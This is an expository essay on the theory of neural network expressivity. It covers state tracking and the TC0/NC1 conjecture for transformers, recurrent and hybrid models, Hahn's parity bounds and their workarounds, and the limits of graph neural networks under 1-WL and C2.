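*State tracking* means computing the state that results from applying a sequence of updates in order, where the states and possible updates come from finite sets. In the shell game, the state is the arrangement of the cups, and each update swaps two of them. The same problem arises in Python programs that swap the values of variables.

With two cups, only the parity of the number of swaps matters, so the problem is in TC0. With five cups, there are 120 arrangements and the order of the swaps matters. The problem is still in NC1 because a circuit can combine pairs of neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine pairs of neighbouring results, and so on. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds, each of constant depth.

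A transformer can also do this, up to a length that depends on its number of layers. In each layer, every position retrieves the combined result for the stretch just before its own and merges the two results, which doubles the length covered. With the right weights, twenty layers are enough for about a million swaps. This leaves open whether a fixed number of layers can be enough for every length.

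In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is *NC1-complete*, meaning that it is in NC1 and that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. His proof converts a circuit, gate by gate, into a long list of rearrangements. The rearrangements for each gate combine to leave all five objects in place if the gate outputs 0, and to move them round a cycle of length five if it outputs 1.

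Let σ be the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. Suppose one list encodes the bit f using σ, and another encodes the bit g using τ. The list for "f and g" consists of the list for f, the list for g, a list that undoes the first and a list that undoes the second, in that order. If f is 0, the first and third parts do nothing and the other two cancel. If g is 0, the second and fourth parts do nothing and the other two cancel. If both bits are 1, the objects go through σ, τ, σ undone and τ undone, which takes them round the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1. This cycle also has length five, so the combined list encodes "f and g" and can be used in the next gate, after renaming the objects if necessary. Adding σ undone to the end of the list for f encodes "not f", and "or" can be built from "and" and "not".

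Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth c·log₂n produces about n²ᶜ rearrangements, which is polynomial in n. Each rearrangement takes at most four swaps.

The construction needs five objects. Two swaps of the same pair cancel, so with two objects the combined list does nothing. With three or four objects, everything cancels after two or three levels of nesting. Algebraists call a group of rearrangements *nonsolvable* if no amount of nesting makes everything cancel. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a study of what transformers can do without writing out their reasoning, states that tracking is NC1-complete for every finite nonsolvable group. The smallest such group is A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

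If TC0 contained the problem of tracking five objects through a sequence of swaps, it would contain all of NC1. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and O(log n)-bit numbers can solve this problem for sequences of every length. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that combine attention with recurrence, the same limit applies to tracking chess games written in some notations.

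The conclusion as stated guarantees only that each such transformer fails on some sequences, but for A5 these failures cannot be very rare. Any sequence g₁, g₂, …, gₙ of rearrangements from the group can be replaced by g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙrₙ, where r₁, …, rₙ are chosen at random from the group and r⁻¹ undoes r. Each entry is now completely random, but the random parts cancel when the entries are combined, leaving the original answer followed by rₙ. A circuit that was right on, for example, 60% of random sequences could therefore solve any particular sequence by randomising it many times, undoing rₙ each time and taking the most common answer. *Ceiling of a Task* derives a limit on the average success rate by assuming that threshold circuits fail on at least one sequence at every sufficiently large length, which is a little stronger than TC0 ≠ NC1.

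### Is TC0 ≠ NC1 still unproved?

Unlike the 1-WL bound, which has a complete proof, this one depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. In 2026, AI systems settled several well-known conjectures in complexity theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results by an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, has 40 entries in theoretical computer science. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none separates TC0 from NC1.

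In November, Anthropic published a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that the permanent, a function of a matrix that resembles the determinant, has no polynomial-size circuits built from addition and multiplication. Lance Fortnow explains in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so the proof does not separate the corresponding Boolean classes or provide a technique for doing so. Eric Allender showed in 1999 that the permanent is outside uniform TC0, but this does not separate uniform TC0 from NC1, because nobody knows whether the permanent is in NC1.

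The conjecture therefore still appears to be open, though known results come close in one sense. Depth-d threshold circuits need about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, where c is roughly 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form for certain NC1-complete problems would imply TC0 ≠ NC1 if it held for every c above 1. If the conjecture were false, the circuit bound on transformers would still hold but would no longer rule out state tracking.

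### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

A recurrent network keeps a state, which it updates after each token using only the old state and the token. This design suits state tracking well, because the network can store the current arrangement of the cups in seven bits and update it after each swap.

*Recall* means retrieving an item given earlier in the input, which is hard for a network with a fixed-size state. Suppose the input is a list of m bits followed by a number i, and the correct output is the i-th bit. If the network were in the same state after two different lists, it would give the same answer for both when i was a position where they differ, and that answer would be wrong for one of them. So the network needs a different state for each of the 2ᵐ lists. A state of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible values, so b must be at least m. Unlike the bound on transformers, this one depends on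 no conjecture. It does depend on the list coming first, because if i came first, the network would only have to remember i and count.

Attention avoids this difficulty because a transformer keeps a key and a value for every token. The position that contains i can use a query that matches the key of the i-th bit and retrieve its value. However, the memory required grows with the length of the text. In one configuration that Merrill and colleagues describe, an attention layer stores 512 MiB (mebibytes, about a million bytes each) for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer stores 1.05 MiB.

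A state of 1.05 MiB has almost nine million bits, so the counting argument alone does not rule out that layer recalling a list of several million bits. Recall must fail once the list is long enough, but a trained network may fail on much shorter lists if it uses its state inefficiently.

### Linear recurrence and the swap matrix

Classical recurrent networks are slow to train because each state can be computed only after the one before. Linear recurrent networks avoid this with an update of the form Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + Bₜ, where S is the state and the matrices A and B depend on the token. Two consecutive updates are equivalent to one update of the same form, with A₁A₂ in place of A and B₁A₂ + B₂ in place of B. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, as in the circuit for the cups.

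Early designs such as S4 and Mamba probably cannot track state with such a simple update, since an earlier paper by Merrill and other colleagues showed in 2024 that they stay within TC0. Mamba, for instance, uses diagonal matrices, which only multiply each number in the state by its own factor. Their product is the same in any order, but the outcome of a shell game depends on the order of the swaps.

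Later designs use richer matrices. The Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers that Merrill and colleagues use have the update

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁·αₜ(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, k is a key vector of length one, and v is a value to store under that key. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old state survives. The factor 2 is a recent addition, due to Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues, and the original design had β alone. To see why it matters, let k = (1, −1)/√2, set α and β to 1, and apply each version of the matrix to a row (a, b) of the state:

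| Matrix | Rows | (a, b) becomes | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I − kkᵀ | (½, ½), (½, ½) | the average of a and b, twice | 1 and 0 |
| I − 2kkᵀ | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (b, a) | 1 and −1 |

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector that it only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Any matrix that swaps two entries turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so it has the eigenvalue −1. Without the factor 2, the matrix multiplies the difference a − b by 1 − β, which is never negative, so the matrix can shrink the difference to zero but cannot reverse it.

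The same method works for five cups. Each cup's contents are stored in a separate column of S, and a token that swaps cups i and j produces a key with 1/√2 in place i, −1/√2 in place j and zeros elsewhere. The update then swaps those two columns and leaves the other three unchanged. GDN's α and β are strictly less than 1, so the swap is exact only when rounding takes them to 1. Otherwise the stored values fade a little with every step.

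So linear recurrent networks can do something that transformers probably cannot, although, like transformers, they process their input largely in parallel. Their upper bound is the class PNC1, which contains NC1. Several large models, including Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, use GDN without the factor 2, so the construction for swaps does not apply to their recurrent layers.

### A problem that needs both

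A *hybrid model*, which mixes attention layers with recurrent ones, can do whatever either kind of layer can do alone, since it can leave the other kind unused. Merrill and colleagues proved that it can do more than either kind alone, using a problem they call *state-based recall*. The input is a string of n bits, five pointers to positions in the string, and n swaps of the pointers. The output is the bit that the first pointer refers to after all the swaps.

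For example, let the bits be 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 and the pointers 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Before any swaps, the first pointer refers to the second bit, which is 1. Swapping the first and third pointers makes it refer to the fifth bit, which is 0. Swapping the third and fourth pointers next leaves the answer at 0. The same problem arises in code that swaps variables and then uses one of them as a list index.

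A hybrid needs only one change of layer type to solve this, and either order works. Recurrent layers can track the pointers through the swaps, and attention can then fetch the bit. Or attention can first fetch the five bits the pointers refer to, and recurrent layers can then apply the swaps to those bits.

State-based recall is hard for recurrent networks because it requires recall, and hard for transformers because it requires state tracking. If the swaps cancel out, the problem reduces to recall, which a recurrent network with too small a state cannot do. If the string has a single 1, at the position the third pointer refers to, the output shows whether that pointer has moved to the front. A circuit that solved state-based recall could therefore track all five objects, using a fixed number of copies with different strings and a few extra swaps at the end. By Barrington's theorem, no transformer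 can do this if TC0 ≠ NC1. Hybrids therefore surpass recurrent networks unconditionally, but the proof that they surpass transformers relies on this conjecture. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on the problem, the hybrid did best on long inputs. They left open whether alternating several times between layer types adds anything.

### Padding and written reasoning

All these bounds concern a single pass through the network, with nothing added to the input. One way to relax this is to append *padding*, blank tokens that give the model more positions at which to compute. TC0 circuits can have any polynomial size, whereas a given transformer's computation grows roughly with the square of the input's length. Polynomially many blank tokens remove this difference, and transformers then recognise exactly the languages in a uniform version of TC0, provided that their attention splits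 its weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

Padding adds width but no depth, so it does not get transformers beyond TC0. However, Merrill and colleagues proved that padded hybrids can recognise every language in uniform NC1. Their proof uses Barrington's theorem directly. The attention layers need the extra positions to translate the problem into a list of swaps, which the recurrent layers then carry out. Padded hybrids can therefore evaluate any formula built from "and", "or", 0 and 1, which padded transformers cannot do if TC0 ≠ NC1. It is unknown whether hybrids can do this without padding.

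Letting the model write intermediate tokens makes a much bigger difference, because it reads each token back as input, which adds another full pass to the depth of the computation. To track the cups, a transformer can write down the arrangement after each swap. Each step then only requires looking up the last arrangement and one swap, which is easy at constant depth. The number of written steps has to grow with the input, because a fixed number of passes still has constant depth and stays within TC0.

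Strobl and colleagues report that transformers with O(log n)-bit numbers and polynomially many intermediate steps recognise exactly the languages in P, the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With unlimited steps and precision, a transformer can simulate any computer program. Some constructions for particular problems are weaker than they sound because their weights depend on the length of the input. With Guhao Feng and colleagues' construction for evaluating arithmetic expressions, for example, a model would have to learn different weights for each maximum length.

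A transformer that writes out its pointers after each swap can therefore solve state-based recall without any recurrent layers, but it must generate a number of tokens proportional to the number of swaps. Writing tokens does not help a recurrent network in the same way. After the network reads the list of bits, it can recall them only from its state, and no token it writes later can restore a bit that the state has lost.

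## The argument for choosing architectures by their expressivity

A theorem that hybrids can solve a problem that transformers probably cannot is not yet a reason to build a hybrid. Getting from the theorem to the choice takes four premises:

1. The bound is true of the network that someone will build, and not just of a simplified version of it.
2. The function or distinction that the weaker architecture lacks matters for the data.
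3. Training finds weights that make the stronger architecture compute this function.
4. What training finds also works on new inputs.

Suppose a team wants a model that predicts what Python programs print, and considers a hybrid because hybrids can track swapped variables. This is a good reason to choose the hybrid only if the TC0 bound applies to the transformer the team would otherwise use, and the programs contain sequences of swaps long enough to make that transformer fail. Gradient descent must also find weights that make the hybrid track the variables, and the hybrid must keep tracking them in programs it has not seen.

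*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) attributes the success of deep learning to a combination of what networks can represent, their statistical properties and how easily gradient descent can train them. Expressivity theorems concern only the first of these. The paper studies representation alone by assuming unlimited perfect data and idealised training, and so in effect takes for granted that training succeeds and that the trained network generalises.

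A bound may also not hold for the network in question. The survey *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) warns against transferring depth results from sum-product networks, whose units only add and multiply, to other designs. Among deep convolutional networks (a common design for images) with ReLU units, a more than negligible share compute functions that small shallow networks can also compute. Whether a bound applies also depends on how the network is run. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes an architecture from a model, which includes the procedure for running it. The TC0 bound covers a single pass through a transformer, but not a chatbot that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

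### Ruling out and ranking

An expressivity bound is enough to rule out an architecture if the bound is true and the task needs a function the architecture cannot represent. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 molecules with yes/no labels, and 40 of them form 20 pairs that the 1-WL test cannot separate, with opposite labels within each pair. Any message-passing network gives both molecules in a pair the same answer, so it gets at least 20 molecules wrong and its accuracy cannot exceed 98%, no matter how it is trained.

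Ranking architectures means comparing trained networks. A 3-WL network that separates all 20 pairs could in principle reach 100% accuracy, but if it overfits and reaches 93% on new molecules while the message-passing network reaches 95%, the ranking is wrong even though the theorem is true. The ranking holds only if training finds a function that uses the extra distinctions, that function generalises, and the more expressive network doesn't lose more accuracy elsewhere than it gains on the 20 pairs.

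Training does not always find a solution that an architecture can represent. In *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026), an ordinary network with ten hidden units could in principle solve the test problems exactly for inputs of up to ten bits, but training did not find the weights. Adding units helped, even though ten were enough in principle. By contrast, the performance of the paper's own networks, which compute polynomials, dropped sharply at the limit that the theory predicts. With three layers, these networks are limited to polynomials of order 4, however many hidden units they have.

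*Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a 2025 seminar by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, describes a similar failure in transformers. One task was to produce a string followed by its copy, and the other was to produce strings in which every symbol appears twice in a row, such as aabbcc. Transformers can easily express both tasks, and a transformer learns each one quickly by itself. But when it had to learn both together, copying took about eight times as long to learn. Training on copying first removed most of the delay. No expressivity result could have predicted that the order of the training data would make such a large difference.

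Two architectures can also have the same expressivity rank and perform very differently. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, presents a message-passing network called FSW-GNN that has exactly the separation power of 1-WL. Unlike GIN, it comes with a guarantee about how far apart its outputs lie. If ρ(G, H) measures how different two graphs are and F is the network's output, then

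c·ρ(G, H) ≤ ‖F(G) − F(H)‖ ≤ C·ρ(G, H)

for fixed positive numbers c and C. The left-hand inequality keeps clearly different graphs from receiving almost identical outputs. On two artificial tasks that require carrying information between distant nodes, FSW-GNN kept 100% accuracy at every distance tested, up to 15 steps, while standard message-passing networks did worse as the distance grew. A ranking by the Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot register this difference.

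### What a theorem offers that an experiment does not

Despite these gaps, theorems have advantages over experiments. When a network performs badly in an experiment, the cause may be the architecture, the data or the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training). Butoi, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computational Expressivity of Neural Language Models* that experiments on language models take a lot of time and resources, and that their findings often fail to generalise or replicate. A proven upper bound on an architecture's expressivity holds for every dataset and choice of hyperparameters, and proving it requires no training. A working group at the seminar that Barcelo and colleagues organised counted impossibility proofs among the most useful things theorists can supply, because they save engineers from trying to build what cannot work.

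A proof also shows which part of the design causes the failure, and this can suggest a repair. One of Sverdlov's examples concerns *geometric graphs*, whose nodes have positions in space, as atoms do. Rotating a molecule should not change a prediction about it, and an easy way to ensure this is to give the network only the edge lengths. But suppose a central atom has two neighbours, each at distance 1. The edge lengths are the same whether the angle between the bonds is 90° or 120°, so the network cannot tell the two shapes apart.

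Sverdlov proved that networks of this kind separate almost all shapes only if the graph is rigid, meaning that its edge lengths determine all the other distances. If nodes can exchange directions, which rotate with the molecule, the graph only has to be connected. In the example, the central atom can add the unit vectors that point to its two neighbours. The sum has length √2 for the 90° angle and 1 for the 120° angle, however the molecule is rotated. Sverdlov built a simple network of this second kind, EGenNet, that separates almost all shapes whenever the graph is connected.

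The second example is the factor 2 in GDN, which allows a recurrent layer to swap two stored values. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks with and without it on programs that swap five variables, where a random guess is right 20% of the time. The recurrent network with the factor was nearly perfect at every length tested, while the one without it scored 21% after 64 swaps and 22% after 128. On a recall task with 128 stored bits, where the theory gives no reason to expect a benefit, the two versions scored 67.6% and 67.2%.

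This confirms the method about as clearly as any result could, but the researchers chose the conditions to suit it. The missing function mattered because computing it was the whole task, and the training programs included lines that revealed the correct values of variables partway through, which made tracking them easier to learn.

### The expressivity thesis

Some researchers go further and treat expressivity as a general goal of design. William Merrill stated this position, the *expressivity thesis*, in his 2025 dissertation, and he and his colleagues restated it in 2026. They hold that an architecture should be "as expressive as possible" while remaining trainable and scalable. A more expressive architecture, in their sense, can represent more of the problems that could occur in natural data. A trainable one is differentiable, so that gradient descent can work, and passes signals through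 all its layers in both directions. Designers who follow the thesis make the class of functions large and rely on training to find a good function in it, so they don't need to know in advance which functions will matter.

The need to scale limits how expressive an architecture can be. An architecture that could solve NP-complete problems exactly in one pass could not process text efficiently unless P = NP. Even one that could solve every problem in P would probably not scale, because most complexity theorists believe that some of these problems are inherently sequential, so extra processors cannot speed them up much.

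This matters because language models train on enormous amounts of text. During training the whole text is available, so a transformer can process every position in it at once, but when the model writes new text, it has to produce one token after another. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) concludes that parallel processing helps only in training, where it gives transformers a crucial advantage over older recurrent networks.

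Parallelism makes transformers efficient to train but also keeps them within TC0, a conflict that Merrill and Sabharwal named the *parallelism tradeoff*. Merrill and colleagues call it the *expressivity-parallelism tradeoff* and argue that transformers do not strike the best balance. The table compares ways of running a model on n tokens, using results from Barcelo and colleagues and from Merrill and colleagues. A "no" in the table assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1.

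| Method | Stages that must run in sequence | Can it track five objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, single pass | a fixed number | no |
| Transformer with blank padding | a fixed number | no |
| Transformer that writes about log n tokens | about log n | no |
| Transformer that repeats its layers | about log n | yes |
| GDN with the factor 2 | about log n | yes |
| Transformer that writes the state after each update | about n | yes |

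For a text of 128,000 tokens, log₂n is about 17. Computers add numbers in pairs, so the sums in attention also take about 17 rounds. In practice, GDN layers are roughly as parallel as attention layers.

Extra stages do not always add expressivity, as the third row shows. There are only polynomially many texts of c·log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A threshold circuit can check all of them at once and select the one whose every token matches what the transformer would have written, so the computation stays in TC0. Repeating the layers helps because each repetition passes on the vectors of all positions, whereas a written token passes on only a few bits. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* contains a related theorem about diffusion models, which generate their output by removing noise over many steps. If the network that performs each step lies in TC0, the whole model does too, even with infinitely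 many steps.

### Do larger classes need more data?

The thesis goes against a classical principle of machine learning, that a larger class of functions needs more data. Ten bits have 1,024 possible inputs, and a class that contains every yes/no function of them can give any answer on an input missing from the training data, so even 1,023 examples do not settle the last answer. The class of parities of a subset of the bits, such as the parity of bits 2, 5 and 9, contains only 1,024 functions. The ten inputs with a single 1 are enough to identify the right one, because the answer on each shows whether the subset includes that bit. But if the true function is not a subset parity, no amount of data will make this smaller class fit it. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat described this conflict for neural networks in 1992 as the bias/variance dilemma.

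Merrill and colleagues reply that training tends to find simple functions, which stops highly expressive networks from overfitting, citing Wilson (2025). In the ten-bit example, suppose that the class contains every function but training always picks a subset parity when one fits the data. Ten examples would then be enough again, as with a class restricted to subset parities, but training could still choose another function if no subset parity fitted.

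The reply depends on the preference suiting the data. It also rests on an empirical claim about the weights that gradient descent finds, rather than a theorem about all weights. The preference could differ between architectures, in which case the more expressive one may still generalise worse. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves suggested that the limits of parallel models might help learning by narrowing the class of functions they can represent, though they had no evidence for this.

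### Real inputs are finite

Another objection to the bounds on sequence models is that real inputs have a maximum length. A large enough lookup table can represent any function on those inputs, so one could conclude that the bounds don't rule out any function in practice.

The usual reply is that the table would be far too large. In *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite*, the computer scientist Walter Savitch worked out how the size of an infinite language's description changes when its strings are limited to a maximum length. His first example is the set of bit strings with an odd number of ones. A *finite-state machine*, which reads a string symbol by symbol and moves between a fixed set of states, needs only two states to recognise it. If the machine must also reject every string longer than n, it has to track the length, which takes at least n + 1 states, so the infinite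 language has the shorter description.

This requires a suitable kind of machine, as another of Savitch's examples shows. The language contains every string made of a bit string w, the letter c, and then w reversed. Three grammar rules generate it: S → 0S0, S → 1S1 and S → c. No finite-state machine can recognise this infinite language, and one that handles every w of up to n bits needs a different state for each w, as in the argument about recall. For n = 20, that is more than two million states. Whether a short description exists therefore depends on whether the infinite language is in the class that the machines can recognise.

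Merrill and colleagues assume that this idea also holds for neural networks. If an architecture can express a task, they suppose, a small part of the network can solve it after a moderate number of examples. If not, the network may still approximate the task with a large table covering the common inputs. This takes at least as many weights and as much training data as the small part would need. They consider an exponential difference natural, but their argument does not require one.

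How much larger the network must be depends on the problem. For recall, the state of a recurrent network has to grow in proportion to the length of the list. Tracking five objects requires much less growth in a transformer, because the number of layers only has to increase with the logarithm of the number of swaps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that logarithmic depth is also enough for other basic tasks, including some that several competing sequence models cannot solve efficiently.

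Tracking objects may require a much larger network if the number of layers is fixed. If TC0 ≠ NC1, threshold circuits of any fixed depth that track five objects must grow in size faster than any polynomial in the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that transformers might still solve such problems easily when n is small.

The finiteness objection does not apply to the 1-WL bound. A message-passing network of any size gives the same output for the two triangles and the six-node ring, so it cannot implement a lookup table with different entries for them.

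## Bounds that turned out loose, and why

An expressivity bound can guide the choice of an architecture only if it holds for the network someone will build. Several well-known bounds don't, even though their proofs are correct. Each proof depends on a condition that is easy to leave out when repeating the result, such as nodes without identifiers, exact arithmetic or a conjecture that later turned out to be false.

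### Parity and the first symbol

Hahn (2019) proved two limits on transformers in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The first applies to *hard attention*, where each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the input bits can make such a transformer ignore all but a few of the others, so it cannot compute parity, which depends on every bit. This argument does not apply to softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. For softmax, Hahn proved that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the final output vector by at most a constant divided by n.

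Suppose all attention scores lie between −a and a. No position can then receive a weight above e²ᵃ/n, so changing one symbol moves each weighted average only slightly. In the next layer, the changed position still differs a lot but has little weight, while the other positions differ only a little. The total effect therefore remains of order 1/n after any fixed number of layers.

Flipping one bit always changes a string's parity, but it changes the network's output less as strings get longer. The outputs for odd and even strings therefore move closer together, and the network's probabilities approach ½. Hahn's abstract concludes that self-attention cannot model languages like parity unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input. But a network that gives every odd string a 0.50001 probability of being odd, and every even string 0.49999, never makes a mistake. Hahn's theorem limits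 the network's confidence, and he wrote that his method could not limit its accuracy.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a softmax transformer that computes parity for strings of every length. It has two layers and places an extra token at position 0, where it produces the answer. Let n be the number of tokens, including the extra one, and k the number of ones. The network works as follows:

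1. The vector at position i starts with the fraction i/n and a number that is +1 if i is even and −1 if i is odd.
2. The first attention layer gives all positions equal weight, so it computes the averages k/n and 1/n.
3. The feed-forward network computes max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), all divided by n. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
4. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The network subtracts what the even head finds from what the odd head finds, and the difference s is positive exactly when k is odd.

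For the string 101, k is 2, so the network marks position 2. This position is even, so s is negative and the network correctly rejects the string.

When n is even, the size of s is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c controls how strongly the heads prefer their positions. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the probability for an odd string exceeds ½ by only about 0.0000004. Training did not find the network's weights, but when Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, it classified all of them correctly, while its confidence fell as Hahn had predicted.

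They also found two ways to raise the confidence. One uses *layer normalisation*, a standard part of transformers that subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by √(variance + ε). If ε is 0, this scales even a tiny output up to a fixed size, so the network can be arbitrarily confident at every length. Hahn's proof assumes that a small change in a layer's input causes a proportionally small change in its output, which is false when the divisor can be arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, ε is always positive to keep the arithmetic stable. Hahn's bound then applies, and in their tests with a positive ε, the confidence still fell as the strings grew longer.

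Hahn's bound also covers a simpler language, FIRST, which contains the bit strings that begin with 1. Recognising it requires looking at only one symbol, but the bound applies because changing that symbol changes the answer. Suppose the first symbol has an attention score of c and every other position has a score of 0. The first symbol's weight is then eᶜ/(eᶜ + n − 1), which is about 0.3% for c = 1 and n = 1,000. A larger c helps at any given length, but no fixed c is enough for all lengths. If the network multiplies every score by log n, however, the weight for c = 1 becomes n/(2n − 1), which is always more than half. Hahn's argument no longer applies, because it needs scores that stay bounded as n grows. Chiang and Cholak proved that scaling gives high confidence for FIRST, but not for parity.

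This calculation describes trained networks well. If each of the other symbols contributes a little to the output, the first symbol is sure to outweigh them only when eᶜ is greater than n − 1. That requires c to be above 2.2 at length 10 and above 6.9 at length 1,000, and training on short strings doesn't require c to be that large. Transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of length 10 did little better than chance at length 1,000, but they were perfect when the scores were multiplied by log n. The same change raised the quality of English-to-Vietnamese translation from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when the training sentences were short and the test sentences long. It made no significant difference when the lengths matched. Hahn's proof therefore identified a real weakness, although it did not show that transformers cannot represent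 these languages.

Chiang and Cholak's parity network still needs the length n in advance because its position vectors contain i/n. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this requirement with a three-layer network. They give position i the number p(i) = i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1), where f is any function of the length that they want the network to compute. The average of the first n of these numbers is f(n). If f(n) = n, for example, the numbers are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the average of the first three is 3. A layer that attends equally to all positions can therefore compute n or ln n. The later layers use such values to make their attention scores grow with the length, as Chiang and Cholak did by hand for FIRST. It is still unknown whether one layer can compute parity with vectors of fixed size.

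Hahn's other example was the language of correctly nested brackets of two types. Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, showed that the difficulty disappears if nesting is at most D levels deep. D + 1 layers are enough even with hard attention, and two layers of softmax attention can generate such strings. Trained networks handled strings longer than those in training with near-perfect accuracy. Yao and colleagues argue that a limit on depth describes human language better than unlimited nesting does, so Hahn's result is weak evidence about how well transformers can handle grammar.

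### More than two variables

Graph networks with a readout in every layer can compute a first-order property outside the logic C2, which had seemed a natural limit for them. Hauke and Wałęga found this property, settling a question that had been open for five years.

The missing condition concerns graph size. C2 and 1-WL separate the same pairs of graphs, but each pair may need a different formula. Defining a property for graphs of every size takes a single formula, and its counting quantifiers have a largest number c. That formula cannot tell c neighbours of some kind from c + 1, whereas a network that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours has no such limit.

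Hauke and Wałęga's property is that a directed graph is a *strict linear order*, like a ranking of players with an arrow from each player to everyone ranked lower. The usual definition uses three variables to say that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. An equivalent check is that no node has an arrow to itself, every two nodes are connected by an arrow, and all nodes have different numbers of outgoing arrows. Counting incoming arrows works equally well.

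Hauke and Wałęga's network first gives each node the number 10ᵐ, where m is the number of arrows coming in. Each node then adds up the numbers of the nodes that point to it. In a ranking of four players, the first numbers are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the sums are 0, 1, 11 and 111. The readout checks that all the first numbers differ and that a node with m incoming arrows has a sum consisting of m ones. No C2 formula can do this. For any C2 formula with quantifiers nested ℓ deep and counts of at most c, Hauke and Wałęga constructed an order of 2ℓc + 3 nodes and a graph that is not an order, which the formula cannot tell apart. The result also holds for undirected graphs, where a path of three edges with coloured middle nodes can replace an arrow.

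Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, proved that sums and ReLU are enough, so a witness does not need powers of ten, which ordinary graph networks do not compute. They showed that a directed graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 arrows and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step walks. With three players, that is three arrows and one two-step walk, from the first player through the second to the third. Reversing the arrow between the first and third players creates a cycle, which has three two-step walks.

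A network can count two-step walks with two rounds of sums. If every node starts with 1, the first round gives each node its number of outgoing arrows, and the second gives it the number of two-step walks that start there. The readout then adds up these walk counts over the graph. The network can also compute n by summing the ones, and n² by summing n over all nodes. Six layers are enough for the whole test.

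Funk and Kojelis also found that the extra power disappears under either of two conditions. One is that no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, as in molecules and road networks. The other is that the sum over neighbours ignores repetitions beyond some fixed number, even if the readout does not. In both cases, the first-order properties that the network can compute are exactly those of graded modal logic with added quantifiers that count nodes in the whole graph, and all of these are in C2.

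The first condition works because a formula needs only finitely many cases when neighbourhood size is bounded. For example, if no node has more than four neighbours, the statement "some node that is not my neighbour is marked" holds when, for some j from 0 to 4, a node has exactly j marked neighbours and the whole graph has at least j + 1 marked nodes (leaving aside whether the node itself is marked). A formula can list these five cases, but it would need infinitely many if neighbourhoods could be of any size.

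Readout networks can express some properties that C2 cannot, so C2 is not an upper bound on their expressivity in general. On graphs like molecules it is an upper bound, but a somewhat loose one. Nobody yet has an exact logical description of what readout networks can express on all graphs.

### Nodes with names

The 1-WL bound assumes that nodes can be told apart only by their features and their place in the graph. Suppose instead that every node has its own number, sends it to its neighbours, and then passes on the list of numbers it received. In a triangle, the lists sent to node 1 show that its neighbours 2 and 3 are also neighbours of each other. No node in a six-node ring has two neighbours that are connected to each other, so a message-passing network with these numbers can distinguish two triangles from the ring.

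Random numbers can also distinguish nodes, because they are almost certainly all different. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier theorem that message-passing networks with random features can approximate every function on graphs of limited size. However, two runs on the same graph can give different outputs, so renumbering the nodes leaves the output unchanged only on average.

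Soeteman and colleagues asked what identifiers add if the answer must not depend on which node has which identifier. With sums and arbitrary COMBINE functions, a network with identifiers can compute every node property determined by the node's surroundings up to a fixed distance. But if the COMBINE functions are continuous, as in ordinary networks, and the output must be positive for "yes" and negative for "no", identifiers add nothing.

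A simple argument covers the case where "yes" means an output of at least 1 and "no" means an output of at most 0. Suppose two nodes have the same 1-WL colour but only one has the property. As all the identifiers shrink towards zero while remaining different, the output stays at least 1 for the node with the property and at most 0 for the other. Because the network is continuous, the same holds in the limit, when all the identifiers are zero. But they then carry no information, so the 1-WL bound requires the two outputs to be equal, which is a contradiction.

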